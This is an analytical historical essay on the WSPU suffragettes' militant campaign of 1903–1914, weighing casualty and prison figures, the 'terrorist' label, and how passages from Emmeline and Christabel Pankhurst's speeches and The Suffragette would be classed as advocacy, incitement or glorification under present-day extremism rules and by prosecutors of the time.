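# Militant suffragette propaganda judged under present-day rules on violent extremism and property destruction

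## The militant campaign and the terms a content rule uses

The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), founded by Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel, campaigned for women's right to vote in Britain from 1903 until the First World War. Between 1912 and 1914 its members smashed windows, set fire to buildings and planted bombs in support of that demand. They used the word "militancy" for all their unlawful tactics, from obstructing a policeman to arson. The leaders openly defended these tactics in speeches and in a weekly newspaper, *The Suffragette*.

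Present-day rules on violent extremism, in UK law and in AI companies' policies, treat a text differently depending on whether it argues for, urges, praises or helps someone commit a crime. Anyone applying these rules to the WSPU's words first needs to know what its members did, how much damage they caused, and who got hurt.

### From petitions to stones

By 1903, women had been demanding the vote for decades. The legal scholar Conor Gearty, in *The Suffragette Movement and Civil Liberties* (2025), traces the demand to a petition of 1832, a second in 1866 with almost 1,500 signatures, and one in 1894 that a quarter of a million women signed. The House of Commons passed motions in favour of the reform year after year, but they led to no legislation because no government would back a bill.

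The WSPU, which the Pankhursts formed on 10 October 1903, set out to make women's suffrage harder to ignore. In October 1905 Christabel Pankhurst and Annie Kenney interrupted a Liberal election meeting in Manchester, refused to pay their fines and went to prison for seven and three days respectively, which drew enormous publicity. According to the history page *What did the Suffragettes Do?*, the *Daily Mail* coined the word "suffragette" in January 1906 to distinguish women who used direct action from the "suffragists", who kept to constitutional methods.

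That distinction matters for any judgement of the texts, because the WSPU spoke for only part of the movement. The largest law-abiding body was the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, led by Millicent Fawcett. A speaker in a recording by The National Archives says that no suffrage society began with violence and that most never endorsed militancy. The Women's Freedom League, whose founders had left the WSPU in 1907, stood between the two and favoured civil disobedience. Two of its members chained themselves to the grille of the ladies' gallery in the Commons in 1908, and by the end of October 1909 over three hundred had together waited more than seven hundred hours to hand the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, a petition. But at a by-election in Bermondsey in 1909, two members poured acid into ballot boxes, and some of it splashed the returning officer's face. Gearty treats this and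 the scattered stone-throwing of 1908 and 1909 as exceptions.

In those early years the WSPU set out to embarrass the Liberal government, chiefly by heckling ministers wherever they spoke. It also sent deputations, groups of women who marched on Parliament to present a petition in person. The thirteenth deputation, in June 1909, ended in about 120 arrests. That December the High Court ruled that the women had a right to petition, but not by deputation. Imprisoned suffragettes had meanwhile begun hunger strikes, and prisons responded by force-feeding them, which another court upheld the same month. Hansard's *Suffragists committed*, an entry in the official record of Parliament, gives the government's count of 351 committals to prison up to August 1909. Of these, 195 were for acts such as assaulting the police or breaking windows, and 156 were for attending unlawful assemblies or refusing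 to promise good behaviour.

After the two court defeats, Emmeline Pankhurst called a truce, which lasted, with interruptions, until November 1911. The Conciliation Bill, a compromise, seemed for a time to offer some women the vote. In November 1910 Asquith said Parliament would have no time for it, and on 18 November, "Black Friday", police broke up a WSPU procession with considerable violence. A year later Asquith announced a bill to give the vote to all men. Even the Conservative women's suffrage association protested, and the WSPU returned to militancy.

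### The campaign of 1912 to 1914

On 1 March 1912 WSPU members broke windows across London's West End, which led to 121 prosecutions. Prosecutors usually charged the women under section 51 of the Malicious Damage Act 1861, which required damage worth more than £5, and defendants disputed the price of glass in court. According to Spartacus Educational's *The Suffragette*, a second party attacked government offices in Whitehall three days later. Police then raided the WSPU's headquarters. Christabel Pankhurst escaped to France, and a jury convicted Emmeline Pankhurst and two colleagues of conspiracy.

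The militants turned next to arson. In July 1912 a policeman arrested Helen Craggs at one in the morning in the garden of Nuneham Courtenay, a cabinet minister's country house. She was carrying fire-raising materials and a note explaining herself. According to The Country Seat's *Inflamed passions* (2021), a history of attacks on country houses, neither Pankhurst appears to have known of the plan. But in October Christabel told Emmeline and Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, who had long helped to run the organisation, that she planned an arson campaign. When they objected, she had them expelled. They kept the old newspaper, *Votes for Women*, and the WSPU replaced it with *The Suffragette*, whose circulation fell from about 17,000 to 10,000 a week once the police began to harass its printers.

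In January 1913 the last chance of adding women to the government's franchise bill disappeared, and the attacks multiplied. In February a bomb damaged a house being built for David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Emmeline Pankhurst took responsibility and received a three-year prison sentence. Her daughter Sylvia, in a passage reproduced by History Learning Site, described women blocking keyholes, painting slogans on park benches and throwing chairs into the Serpentine while others burned buildings. The worst month was probably May 1913, for which the historian Fern Riddell, in a talk published by The National Archives, counts 52 arson and bomb attacks.

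Parliament had by then passed the "Cat and Mouse Act", which let prisons release hunger strikers and rearrest them when they recovered. Emily Davison died in June after the King's horse struck her at the Derby. Suffragettes continued to set fires in 1914, and one slashed Velázquez's *Rokeby Venus* in the National Gallery. *Regular Terrors*, in the London Review of Books, puts the number of buildings set on fire in the first seven months of that year at a hundred. When war broke out in August, the government released its suffragette prisoners and the WSPU stopped its militant campaign. Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928.

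### Who counted, and what

Most later writers use the count by C. J. Bearman, a historian who published a study of suffragette violence in the *English Historical Review* in 2005. He found 337 incidents. According to The Country Seat, he took them from the attacks that *The Suffragette* claimed in its weekly reports. He thought the true total might be over 500, according to the Wikipedia article *Suffragette bombing and arson campaign*.

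So the best figure for the scale of the violence is based on the WSPU's own propaganda. Editors who wanted the campaign to look formidable had a motive to claim accidental fires, and their columns would omit attacks they never heard of or preferred not to mention. The number 337 is safest as a count of the attacks the WSPU was willing to claim, which is still useful for a study of its publicity.

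A. E. Metcalfe's *Woman's Effort* (1917) provides a partial check. Its tables list claimed attacks with dates and estimated damage, but cover only January to July 1914. A reviewer in The Spectator (1917) thought Metcalfe far from dispassionate but accepted that she had recorded what actually happened. The Country Seat combined her tables with other sources and counted 31 attacks on country houses in 1913 and 1914, less than a tenth of Bearman's total.

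Estimates of cost are less precise. *Suffragette bombing and arson campaign* gives £700,000 for damage and between £1 million and £2 million for the campaign's total cost. If the £700,000 and Bearman's 337 incidents cover roughly the same attacks, the average is about £2,000 each, which is plausible given the recorded losses from individual attacks. Fire did about £400 of damage to an institute in Hampstead Garden Suburb, and between £7,000 and £10,000 to the grandstand at Hurst Park racecourse, by the estimate in Hillingdon Council's *'Deeds not Words'*. Sylvia Pankhurst put the loss at Redlynch House in Somerset at £40,000.

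The prison figures are more reliable because the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, had to give them to Parliament. Hansard (1913) records his answer of April 1913:

| Year | Women imprisoned | Men imprisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 113 | 3 |
| 1911 | 182 | 6 |
| 1912 | 238 | 2 |
| 1913 (to early April) | 66 | 4 |

Gearty, relying on McKenna's statement of June 1914, gives 288 women for 1912 instead of 238, and 183 prisoners for the whole of 1913. A slip of one digit or a later recount would explain the gap of fifty. The lower figure is better supported, since an answer of January 1913, also in Hansard (1913), gives 240 cases for 1912, which is exactly 238 women and two men. The authorities reduced or cancelled the sentence in 84 of those cases, according to the same answer. Prison staff forcibly fed 57 of the 1912 prisoners and had to release 23 of those for their health.

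These figures count admissions to prison on conviction. They exclude people on remand and give little information about arrests, which the police did not ordinarily report to McKenna's department, as he explained in another answer in Hansard (1913). Riddell, in *The Weaker Sex?* (2015), cites research at the University of Manchester that found 1,214 court appearances by suffragette activists between 1906 and 1914. Most of these defendants had come before a court on suffrage charges only once before. Riddell takes this as evidence against the idea that a handful of devotees carried out the whole campaign, although she also shows that some women, including the music-hall artist Kitty Marion, carried out attacks in many parts of the country.

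### The claim to have spared human life

Emmeline Pankhurst said that the moving spirit of militancy was a "deep and abiding reverence for human life", and that the country houses her followers burned were all unoccupied. Some evidence supports this. Annie Kenney recalls in her memoirs that Emmeline and Christabel opposed the taking of life. Most targets were buildings and other property, and Riddell, who is no apologist for the WSPU, concedes that attacks on buildings and communications posed limited risk to the public.

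The injuries are hard to reconcile with the rest of the claim. Chemicals that suffragettes left in the post severely injured four postmen in Dundee in early 1913. In Dublin in July 1912, four women tried to set fire to the Theatre Royal during a packed matinee that Asquith was attending. The same day, one of the women threw a hatchet at Asquith and cut the Irish politician John Redmond on the ear. *Suffragette bombing and arson campaign* counts at least 24 people injured, two of them suffragettes, and at least four killed.

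The deaths need more care than the injuries. The article connects two of them to fires around Bradford in June 1913, for which *The Suffragette* claimed responsibility, and two more to a fire at Portsmouth dockyard that December, for which the article mentions no claim. The Bradford deaths are therefore more strongly linked to the campaign, but the newspaper's claim does not prove that its supporters lit the fires.

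Near misses are better evidence of how much care the attackers took. In March 1913 a policeman saw flames coming through the roof of the Hampstead institute just after midnight and got the caretaker's family out. HGS Heritage's *Arson in Hampstead Garden Suburb* warns that the evidence against suffragettes in that case is circumstantial. The evidence is less circumstantial in other cases. Arsonists set fire to Aberuchill Castle in Perthshire in February 1914 with the servants inside. A bomb exploded in Westminster Abbey that June while some 80 to 100 people were in the building. Another bomb, beside a reservoir near Penistone, could have sent 138 million gallons of water into populated valleys if it had worked. In May 1913 postal workers intercepted a device addressed to the magistrate Henry Curtis-Bennett, so the sender cannot have been thinking only of property.

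The WSPU's claim is fairly accurate as a description of policy. The leaders did not set out to kill, and hundreds of attacks intended to kill would have left many more people dead. But the claim is wrong about the risk to others, since some people escaped because a policeman was passing or because a bomb did too little damage.

### Whether to call it terrorism

*Suffragette bombing and arson campaign* quotes Bearman's 2005 verdict that the intention was "certainly terrorist in terms of the word's definition". In *An Army Without Discipline?* (2007), Bearman again wrote of the "terrorist tactics of 1912–14" and rejected the usual explanation that damage to property began as a response to wrongs the women had suffered. He examined more than thirty demonstrations in 1909 and argued that paid WSPU staff or "professional" militants had carried out or led them, and that changes of tactics pointed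 to direction from above.

Bearman then compared the suffragettes with modern Islamic terrorists in *BBC History Magazine*, and a public quarrel followed. According to Times Higher Education's *Row erupts over suffragette tale*, he said that terrorists always describe their violence as defensive, and he accused fellow historians of uncritically accepting the suffragettes' own "lies, exaggerations and suppressions". A letter to Times Higher Education in his defence proposed using "militancy" for railings and disrupted meetings and "violence" for arson and personal attacks, a distinction the WSPU's leaders had not made.

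Riddell reaches a similar conclusion less combatively. She argues that all the violent acts can count as acts of terror because the women meant them to change minds through threats instead of reasons, and then carried the threats out. She also points out that newspapers of the time called the attacks "outrages", the word they had used for Irish republican bombings. In Time, she traces the milder story, that the violence amounted to a few stones and some fireworks, to former suffragettes who shaped how people remembered the movement after the war.

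June Purvis, a biographer of Emmeline Pankhurst, is the best-known historian to oppose the label "terrorist". Even Riddell admits that most historians would baulk at the word, though they would accept "political extremism". Opponents of the label point first to the militants' targets, because terrorism ordinarily suggests an intention to kill or maim at random, which the WSPU's leaders disclaimed. In the foreword to *My own story*, which she finished as Europe's armies mobilised in 1914, Emmeline Pankhurst wrote that the women's militancy would seem mild beside the bloodshed of men's wars. Defenders also cite provocation by the state, which had denied these women the vote in parliamentary elections, beaten some of them on Black Friday and forcibly fed others in prison.

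Much of the disagreement is about how to define terrorism. If it means frightening a government and public into a political change by destroying things, the campaign of 1913 and 1914 fits, regardless of the provocation. If it requires an aim to kill, the organisation as a whole does not fit, though a few of its members might. Bearman could be wrong about who started the violence in 1909 and still be right about the bombs.

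### Five kinds of speech

The label "terrorist" settles some questions under a modern rule, such as whether a ban on supporting a named organisation applies. But most judgements about a text depend more narrowly on what it encourages or enables readers to do. The five terms in the table cover the possibilities, and the last column gives invented examples, all about breaking a window.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
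|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Arguing that a cause is right, or that unlawful action for it is justified, without help in carrying the action out | "A government that will not listen to women has no right to complain about a broken window." |
| Incitement | Urging others to commit a crime | "Go out tonight and break a window." |
| Glorification | Praising or celebrating unlawful violence | "The woman who broke the minister's window is the bravest in England." |
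| Facilitation | Giving practical help towards an unlawful act, such as a method, a target, a time or materials | "Your hammer is behind the tea-room counter; collect it before you go for the window on Friday." |
| Operational content | Text that would help someone carry out an attack, whatever its politics | "The watchman leaves at two, and nobody can see the side window from the street." |

Officials of the period moved between advocacy and incitement without noticing the difference. Gearty quotes McKenna telling the Commons in 1913 that any newspaper which published "incitements to crime" was liable to prosecution and, almost immediately afterwards, that so was anyone concerned in a paper which "advocates crime". As the table defines the terms, these are different accusations. An essay on why window-breaking is justified advocates it. It becomes incitement if the writer also tells readers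 to break windows. A speaker can incite without using an imperative if the audience is already holding stones.

Glorification praises an act somebody has already committed. UK terrorism law also requires that the audience would infer that they should copy the act. Whether the sentence about the bravest woman in England meets that requirement might depend on who heard it and when.

The last two rows overlap heavily but describe different things. Facilitation is something one person does to help another commit a crime, while operational content is a property of the words alone. The sentence about the watchman contains nothing political, and it is equally useful to a burglar whether it comes from a militant's leaflet, a security firm's report or a novel. Naming a target does not always help someone attack it. In 1908 the WSPU's leaders went to prison over a handbill that asked the public to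 "help the suffragettes to rush the House of Commons". The handbill was incitement because it urged an unlawful act at a named place, but naming the place gave no practical help because Londoners already knew where Parliament was.

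## What the speeches and The Suffragette said

The 1908 handbill made a single request, so one label was enough. Most WSPU texts are longer and do several things at once. In one speech Emmeline Pankhurst could thank women for throwing stones, explain why stones worked and ask for more volunteers. Anyone judging such a text has to find a reliable copy, establish who was speaking to whom, and then work out what each part does.

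### Choosing and sorting the passages

The militants' words reached the public mainly through two weekly newspapers that are easy to confuse. Both came out on Fridays, cost a penny and covered the same events. On 21 March 1913 a reader could have bought No. 23 of *The Suffragette* (1913), which called itself the official organ of the WSPU, or No. 263 of *Votes for Women* (1913), which had the Pethick-Lawrences' names under the title. The masthead is the safest way to tell them apart in a library scan. The Pethick-Lawrences took *Votes for Women* with them when they left the WSPU in October 1912, so later issues are evidence of what friendly outsiders thought and show little about WSPU policy.

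The judgment also depends on how much text is considered at once. That issue of *The Suffragette* reported a house fire at Cheam in Surrey, complained that husbands were collecting maternity benefit, and advertised a bedroom suite at £15 10s. If the whole issue is treated as one text, a few lines determine the judgment on everything else, but if each sentence is treated separately, it is hard to tell whom the writer was addressing, or why. The seven test passages are therefore speeches, articles or short items that make sense by themselves.

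These passages do six things: justify, urge, threaten, celebrate, report and raise money. Justifying unlawful action is advocacy, urging it is incitement, and celebrating it is glorification if the act was violent. None of the five terms in the previous section is specific to threats, reports or appeals for money, any of which may or may not give practical help to an attacker. Most of the passages do more than one of these things, so the table lists the main one first.

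| Passage | Date and setting | Words | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken Pane | February 1912, Connaught Rooms, London; printed in *Votes for Women* | "Be prepared to use that argument" | Urges; also celebrates, justifies and threatens |
| Albert Hall | 17 October 1912, Royal Albert Hall, London | "Those of you who can break windows—break them" | Urges; also justifies and threatens |
| Hartford | 13 November 1913, Hartford, Connecticut | "Freedom or Death" (title) | Justifies |
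| Front Page | 14 March 1913, *The Suffragette* | "The law is powerless to repress the militant women" | Celebrates; arguably threatens |
| Right to Rebel | 4 July 1913, *The Suffragette*, p. 634 | "The right to rebel" (title) | Justifies, to judge by the title |
| Attack Report | 25 July 1913, *The Suffragette* | "a fire attributed by the Press to Suffragettes" | Reports |
| Defence Fund | 13 June 1913, *The Suffragette*, p. 573 | "A Legal Defence Fund" (title) | Raises money |

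### The three speeches

Emmeline Pankhurst gave the Broken Pane speech as a toast to women who had just left Holloway prison. Speaking While Female's *The Argument of the Broken Pane*, a transcript in an online collection of women's speeches, dates it only to about 1911 or 1912. She probably gave it in February 1912, because she credited her guests' protest on 21 November with the political progress of the past three months, and Google Arts & Culture quotes the same words from *Votes for Women* of 23 February 1912. WSPU members broke the West End windows a week after the paper printed the speech.

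She told the company that they would thank the guests of honour, who had gone to prison for throwing stones, by imitating them as soon as they could. Success depended on numbers, she said, so every woman who could should join the next demonstration, and no husband should dare to stand in the way. She said she would lead it herself and intended to use stones, and she told the volunteers to be ready to do the same. She left the final decision to each woman's conscience. She gave no date, address or advice on technique, though many of her listeners hardly needed such advice.

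Pankhurst also made a conditional threat in the speech. She said that the WSPU would use nothing stronger than stones if stones were enough, but that some women were prepared to arm themselves if necessary, as women in the Chinese revolution had done.

Eight months later, at the Albert Hall, Emmeline Pankhurst (1912) made a more restrictive promise in *I Incite This Meeting to Rebellion*. It was her first public speech since leaving prison, and her audience had learned that morning of the break with the Pethick-Lawrences. She said that it never had been and never would be WSPU policy "recklessly to endanger human life". She argued that such recklessness was the method of men at war, and that it would also be bad tactics because governments cared more about the security of property. The second reason would no longer hold if a government turned out to care more about lives, which makes the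 promise a little weaker than it sounds.

She then told her followers to be militant, each in her own way, and offered five ways:

- going to the House of Commons and refusing to leave without satisfaction
- confronting Cabinet ministers at their meetings, in front of hostile crowds
- joining the WSPU's campaign against government candidates at by-elections
- breaking windows
- attacking "the secret idol of property" further

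The by-election work was ordinary politics. The window-breaking was a crime, and Pankhurst directly told her listeners to do it. Her last suggestion is the vaguest and probably the most serious. She named no method or target, but the police had caught Helen Craggs with fire-raising materials three months earlier, and Christabel was planning the arson campaign that same month. Some people in the hall could have guessed that "further" might include arson, though an outsider reading only the text might think it meant breaking more windows.

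The speech's most famous sentence, "I incite this meeting to rebellion", is in some ways less incriminating than the sentence about windows. Pankhurst introduced it as her last word to the government, and she had already told her audience what to do. She was daring ministers to arrest her while they left alone the leaders in Ulster, the northern province of Ireland, where Unionists were threatening armed resistance to Irish self-government. In front of several thousand witnesses, she used the legal term for what she had just done. She also threatened that the WSPU's members would not stay in prison while the Ulster leaders were free.

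In November 1913, while touring the United States, Pankhurst told an audience in Hartford that she had come as a soldier on leave from a civil war, to explain why women in Britain were fighting it. She was asking Americans to understand militancy, though few of them could have taken part in it.

In *Kill Me, Or Give Me My Freedom!* (Speaking While Female), her speech at the London Pavilion on 14 July 1913, Emmeline Pankhurst repeated what she had already told the British government, that she would either become a voter or force it to kill her. Hunger strikes had made this threat credible, and it was unusual because the life at stake was her own.

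### The four passages from the newspaper

*The Suffragette*'s 1913 front page, *The Majesty of the Law*, has two short paragraphs under a drawing borrowed, with permission, from the humorous weekly *Punch*. The drawing shows the figure of Justice carrying a "Votes for Women" banner and a sword labelled "Hunger Strike". Below it, *The Suffragette* claims that the law can no longer protect property or keep order, that Justice has gone over to the militants, and that prison, torture and even death will not make them surrender.

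The text celebrates the women's courage and the state's failure to stop them, but it contains no call to action. A shopkeeper might well have taken the line about property as a threat, although the line mentions no specific property and contains no demand.

Part of it was a factual claim that the law was failing, and the Home Secretary partly agreed. *Votes for Women* of 21 March reported McKenna's complaint to the Commons that these women "no more feared death" than the Sudanese soldiers who had fought under the Mahdi. Asquith had told Parliament that the government was considering a new law to deal with them. A rule that treated every such claim as glorification would also cover much parliamentary debate.

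Several reports of burned houses could serve as Attack Report. The National Archives' *Suffragette news articles* is part of an index that officials compiled of passages they thought incited crime. It lists a mansion on 20 June, a country house the following week and a Scottish castle on 4 July. The best short example is in *The Suffragette* (1913) of 25 July, in a review of the week that covered protests during Asquith's visit to Birmingham. *The Suffragette* mentioned broken windows, false fire alarms and a fire in an empty house at Perry Bar. It attributed the fire to suffragettes only on the authority of other newspapers, but two sentences later it described all these events as demonstrations against the "Cat and Mouse Act" and the denial of the vote.

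*The Suffragette* reported the Cheam fire in the same way in March, writing that militants were "believed to be responsible". If Bearman counted items like these among the attacks that the paper claimed, some of the 337 in the previous section are attributions that the editors repeated and used but did not quite assert themselves. But the wording does not show that the WSPU was uninvolved, because a cautious editor had an obvious legal reason to write like this.

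A longer report in the July issue names streets and buildings, describes the objects that women threw at windows and explains how the police guarded the approaches to Asquith's hotel. These events had already happened, and the editors took some of the account from the *Birmingham Daily Mail*. The newspaper also reported incitement by a speaker, Mary Hawkesley, who asked a crowd of about 500 to follow her to the hotel, where she tried to break a window.

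There is also some comedy. One prisoner, about four foot six, gave her name as Eliza and her age as 95, and according to the report a burly caretaker had to call two constables before he dared to tackle her. The writer is clearly on Eliza's side, though no sentence praises her.

"Right to Rebel" is harder to classify because the index gives only its title, page and columns. It was a substantial article, three columns long. A fortnight earlier, the paper had run another called "I am a rebel" by Annie Kenney. Museum of London's *The Suffragette, July 4th 1913* describes the front of the issue, which had photographs of Kenney and three colleagues under the heading "Cat and Mouse Torture". The four women were serving sentences for conspiracy and faced rearrest under the Cat and Mouse Act.

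The title suggests that the article offers a justification, but at three columns it could also urge action, so any label for it is provisional. The closest guide to its likely argument is Emmeline Pankhurst's speech at the Pavilion ten days later, in which she said that women were rebels because they had no other way of getting redress.

The index also lists "Defence Fund" and dates its first appearance, on page 573, "13. 8 1913". August must be a slip for June, since page 591 is in the issue of 20 June and page 573 must be earlier. Lewis Suffrage Collection's *The Suffragette. Vol. I, no. 35. June 13, 1913* (1913) confirms that the paper published an issue on 13 June. Similar entries follow on 20 June, 27 June and 11 July, so this was a running appeal.

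In her treasurer's note of 25 July in *The Suffragette*, Emmeline Pankhurst appealed for money for the WSPU's general fund, which had passed £144,000 by early March 1913, towards a target of £250,000. She appealed especially to members who could not, or would not, take an active part in the struggle, and called a strong financial position "a most important weapon" against the government. She also described the WSPU's work as "constitutional". Money given in response could have paid for leaflets, hall hire or an arsonist's expenses, and donors had no way of knowing which. A legal defence fund is different because it pays for lawyers for people already accused, whatever they did.

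### The argument for damaging property

The fullest defence of militancy appeared outside the WSPU's own press. Christabel Pankhurst (1913), in *Women's hidden discontent*, set it out that November for readers of the *New Statesman*, a political weekly that had started a few months before. Together with her mother's speeches, it gives an argument with four premises:

1. Women have no vote, so they have not consented to the laws and have no lawful way to change them.
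2. Men without votes won reform by riot and rebellion.
3. Governments value property above women's lives, so damage to property moves them when injury to women does not.
4. Women have tried peaceful means for decades, and those means have failed.

The conclusion is that women may damage property until they get the vote, provided that they do not endanger life.

Christabel applied the first premise to every law. She argued that whether breaking a law is right or wrong depends on the nature of the law and the authority of whoever made it. Every law on the statute book was bad as far as women were concerned, because men had made it without women's consent. This argument would excuse refusing to pay a tax or marching where the police had forbidden it, but it would equally excuse breaking the law against murder. The WSPU therefore needed a different reason to stop at property.

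Emmeline made a narrower and better point at the Pavilion when she compared herself with Edward Carson, the Unionist leader. She said that they were both rebels, but he was free while she was a felon, even though he and his followers had constitutional means of redress and women had none. She answered the charge that the militants wanted anarchy by saying that a country that claimed to have representative government but denied it to more than half its people was already in anarchy, and that the women were trying to end it.

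The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In Broken Pane, Emmeline drew on the European revolutions of 1848, and at the Albert Hall she invoked the Chartists, who had campaigned for working men's votes in the 1830s and 1840s. Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions, and most of the revolutions of 1848 collapsed. She attributed the failure of such struggles to a lack of courage or numbers. Christabel gave the same explanation for the WSPU's own lack of success, writing that it had not yet won because too few women had been militant. She wrote that "experiment alone can determine" how many would be enough. By that reasoning, no failure could count against militancy, because it could always be blamed on too few women having joined.

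The second premise is stronger when it relies on what politicians said. An April 1913 article in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, accused Cabinet ministers of direct incitement, beginning with Prime Minister Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman's 1906 advice to suffragists. At the Albert Hall, Emmeline said that ministers admitted women's demand was just but wanted the same proof of earnestness that earlier governments had received. Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative who supported women's suffrage, said that if men had been treated in the same way the result would have been "an insurrection". These statements don't show that arson would work, but they make it harder for those ministers to call the militants' reading of history absurd.

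The third premise contains two claims that the speakers often failed to separate. One is the moral claim that a woman's life and limbs are worth more than panes of glass, which almost nobody would deny. The other is a prediction that a government will respond to broken glass when it will not respond to injured women. The National Archives (2018) describes window-smashing as an attempt to prove this about the government's priorities. Emmeline thought experience had already proved it. She said in Broken Pane that women had gone to Parliament Square for years and come back injured, and that they had made more progress, with less hurt to themselves, by breaking windows. After Black Friday, that was a serious practical reason to prefer breaking windows.

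*Votes for Women* of 21 March 1913 compared two reports from the same column of the *Standard*. One described an attack on WSPU speakers in Hyde Park. Crowds had hit them in the face with clods of earth, and according to *The Suffragette* the police arrested nobody. The other reported that a woman had been sentenced to a fine of 40 shillings or a month in prison for throwing a pot of paint at the Home Office. She had hurt no one and done no damage. The contrast is striking, but it comes from one week's news, and the editors of *Votes for Women* had gone looking for it.

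The militants could cite a broken promise in support of the fourth premise. On 23 February 1912, the day *Votes for Women* printed Broken Pane, Lloyd George told an audience at the Albert Hall that to suggest the government might draft its reform bill to exclude women was to accuse it of "deep dishonour". In June 1913 the Pethick-Lawrences put his words on the front of *Votes for Women* (1913), under a cartoon called "Whitewash that won't stay on" and beside the Speaker's ruling on how the bill had been drafted. By then the amendment that would have included women had failed. This is good evidence that women could not rely on the Liberal leaders. The claim that peaceful means were exhausted is stronger, because it requires that every lawful method women had not yet tried would also have failed.

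Christabel also defended violence more generally, arguing that its moral character depends entirely on its motive and object. As proof she listed breaking an egg, hammering a nail, tunnelling through rock and forcing a way into a burning house to save a child. These examples give her argument little support, because the egg and the nail belong to the person using force on them, and the owner of the burning house would presumably be glad of the rescue. A tobacconist whose window a suffragette had smashed was in a different position, particularly if he had no say in the franchise bill. Christabel told male critics that they could stop militancy by giving women the vote, and told everyone else that liberty might be worth "some broken windows or a blaze or two".

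The militants also compared their damage with the damage governments did in war. After mentioning the fire at Cheam, *The Suffragette* asked how burning an empty house compared with the bombardment of Scutari and Adrianople, two besieged cities in the Balkan war. On the same page, it claimed that women's violence "affects only property", though the chemicals in the post at Dundee had burned the postmen a few weeks earlier.

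### The law-abiding suffragists' answer

Millicent Fawcett's suffragists wanted the same vote but thought militancy was the wrong way to get it. Christabel repeated several of their objections in her article in order to refute them, so she is not a neutral source, but she quoted one passage directly from their official paper. Its writer declared that "the world is governed by ideas, and force is helpless against them," and gave as examples Joan of Arc's faith against the English and the spirit of William of Orange's people against Spain.

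Christabel replied that Joan of Arc and William of Orange had used armies. This is a fair criticism of those examples, but it does not address the underlying point that a campaign for the vote in a parliamentary country has to persuade people, and that burning their property is a poor way to do so.

Her opponents also pointed to countries where women had won the vote peacefully. She answered that the comparison was misleading because British politicians were unusually prejudiced and British politics unusually important to men. But she then claimed that most of the victories abroad had come since British militancy attracted the world's attention. She gave far too little support for this claim. Those victories may have had local causes, and if conditions abroad were too different to teach British women anything, it is hard to see how British militancy helped women win the vote there.

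Some objected that militancy "rouses the beast in men". Christabel thought it better for strong, well-fed women to draw out that brutality and defeat it than to let men inflict it on exploited women. She also accused the law-abiding leaders of inconsistency, because some of them had supported the South African war, with its farm-burning and concentration camps. The accusation fits Fawcett, who had backed the war. It would be a serious objection to a pacifist, but less troubling to someone who thinks that states may fight wars and citizens may not burn houses.

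In July 1913 the law-abiding suffragists also gave a practical answer by walking to London in groups from all over the country, calling themselves pilgrims. They reported friendly crowds and no hostility except from hooligans. *The Suffragette* praised the march in its issue of 25 July and asked what the pilgrims would do next to turn this favourable opinion into an Act of Parliament.

It was a good question, because friendly motions in the Commons had led to no Act and another show of support was unlikely to be enough. But the militants had no better answer, since sixteen months of breaking windows and setting fires had not produced an Act either.

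### The anti-suffragists and the hostile press

Opponents of women's suffrage had less reason to care whether militancy was a good strategy. Many of them regarded men's physical strength as decisive, according to *The Suffragette*, which replied in July 1913 by celebrating a fourteen-year-old girl who had beaten several men in a swim across Paris. Others said that most women did not want the vote. Emmeline Pankhurst told her Pavilion audience that some men predicted women would go on breaking laws to get their way even after they had the vote. She answered that women broke laws because they had no voice in making them and would be law-abiding once they had one.

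Some critics of militancy did not oppose women's suffrage. New Zealand newspapers in the Papers Past archive are a good example, since women there had voted since 1893. *Militant Women* (1913), an editorial in the New Zealand Times, denied that the militants spoke for the women of England and called violence both unconvincing and unwomanly. Another editorial that February blamed the British government for not dealing severely with "hysterical offenders". Its writer thought the women mattered little as individuals and worried more about a reaction against women's suffrage. Fawcett's suffragists made the same strategic objection.

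A December 1912 comment in Papers Past addressed the weakest part of the militants' case. Emmeline Pankhurst had said she had no intention of endangering life, and the writer could not see how that fitted with attempts to set fire to buildings. In her article almost a year later, Christabel defended violence in general and the destruction of property in particular, but she did not explain how a woman setting a fire at night could be sure that nobody was inside.

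Other objections were weaker. Opponents said it was illogical for suffragettes who broke the law to accept police protection from hostile crowds. *Votes for Women* answered that a motorist who boasts of speeding may still call the police when a burglar attacks him. The *Westminster Gazette* deplored the scenes in Hyde Park but called them a "retort in kind". The Pethick-Lawrences replied that the women had attacked property, while the crowd had attacked women.

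Lord Robert Cecil's position annoyed the WSPU more than most. He had said the government had no right to treat women so provocatively, but in March 1913 he called on it to enforce the law against them. *The Suffragette* accused him of falling below his own standards and asked why he did not demand the same treatment for Ulster. The question about Ulster was fair, but Cecil's two statements were consistent, because a government can be to blame for provoking a crime and still have a duty to stop it.

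## How prosecutors of 1912 to 1914 sorted the same texts

The government tried to stop militancy partly by prosecuting people for words. Its lawyers had to choose which speeches and newspaper columns a court would treat as criminal, and which people to prosecute from among the speaker, the editor, the printer and the man who rented out the hall. They relied mostly on the offences of incitement and conspiracy (an agreement to break the law). Magistrates could also demand promises of good behaviour from people who had not been convicted of anything.

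### The window-smashing trial of 1912

On 16 May 1912 Emmeline Pankhurst and the Pethick-Lawrences came before Mr Justice Coleridge and a jury at the Central Criminal Court. According to Gearty, they were charged with conspiring with Christabel Pankhurst and others "to incite members of the WSPU" to do at least £5 of damage to windows. The prosecution had to prove an agreement to urge members to do this, but not that any of the three had thrown a stone or that a particular speech had led a particular woman to act. The Broken Pane speech is the kind of text that suits such a charge.

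Prosecutors also collected evidence of organisation. The National Archives' *Window smashing campaign* reproduces part of a statement they took for the trial from Lillian Ball, a suffragette. She described going to the Gardenia, a restaurant, at about six o'clock on 4 March, the day of the attack on Whitehall. She showed her card to several people on the stairs and found women sitting in groups in a room where nobody was serving refreshments. A speech is easier to call incitement when a witness can describe people assembling afterwards.

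The jury was not sympathetic. The court had already discharged one juror, who said he had conducted an overture by the suffragette composer Ethel Smyth. Some of the remaining jurors called out "Hear, hear" when the judge questioned the relevance of a defence argument. Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, who was defending himself, suggested giving the jurors a file of the newspaper he was relying on, but the foreman replied that they did not think it necessary. They convicted three people largely for inciting language, after declining a file that would have shown more of its context.

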